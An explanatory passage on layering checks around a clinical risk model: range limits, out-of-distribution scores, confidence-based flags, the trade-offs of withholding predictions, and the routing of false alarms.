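If confidence fails a feature-scaling test, a developer shouldn't rely on confidence alone to protect against that fault. The developer should add a check that catches the fault, but needn't discard the model, which may predict well from clean records. After a pass, the developer can claim that the detector catches the tested fault, at the tested threshold, in data like the hospital's own. A pass doesn't justify skipping tests on unfamiliar patients or trusting every unflagged prediction.

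Invalid values, unfamiliar patients and ambiguous cases need different checks because they call for different responses.

| Problem | Check | Response to a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record contains an impossible value | Range limits and consistency rules, on both raw readings and computed features | Withhold the prediction, measure again or correct the entry, then rerun the model |
| The record is unlike the training data | Eligibility rules and a distance or density score | Withhold the prediction or mark it as unreliable, and have a clinician assess the patient without it |
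| The record is familiar but the outcome is unclear | Confidence, or the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction | Show the risk, or give no answer if the task requires a yes or no |

The order of the checks matters because the model's confidence on a corrupted record isn't useful information about the patient. In the one-feature example, the range check catches every heart rate with an added zero but none of the doubled ones, most of which the low-confidence check catches. Neither check is enough alone, but together they cover both faults fairly well.

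*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes a system that similarly uses separate methods for the two tasks. It uses a score to identify tissue slides outside the model's scope, and conformal prediction to give a set of possible diagnoses designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. An ambiguous slide can therefore receive two diagnoses instead of one confident guess.

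Zadorozhny and colleagues believe that patients who are poorly represented in the training data should not receive a prediction. But when Meijerink and colleagues excluded the patients their variational autoencoder found most unusual, the mortality model's AUROC fell slightly on the remaining intensive-care patients. They suggest that some of the excluded patients were extremely sick, which made them both rare and easy to predict. They consider the drop acceptable because clinicians don't need a model to recognise such patients. If the ward's software sorts patients by risk, though, it must not put those without a score at the bottom of the list.

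Ambiguous cases need a different rule. Meijerink and colleagues argue that a risk model should report an uncertain prediction when the data allow nothing better, and withhold an answer only where it has to choose between two labels. Even then, excluding uncertain patients can make the AUROC worse. This happened in a model trained without extra weight on deaths, where the uncertain patients included many of those who died.

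Each additional check also adds false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 5% of clean records, together they flag about 14%. Developers can reduce the burden on clinicians by logging alarms about features that barely affect the prediction, instead of showing them at the bedside.

The number of flags also helps determine who should respond. A flag on one patient should go to the bedside clinician. If the system flags half a ward within an hour, the cause is more likely to be a device or a software update, and the alert should go to the people who maintain them.
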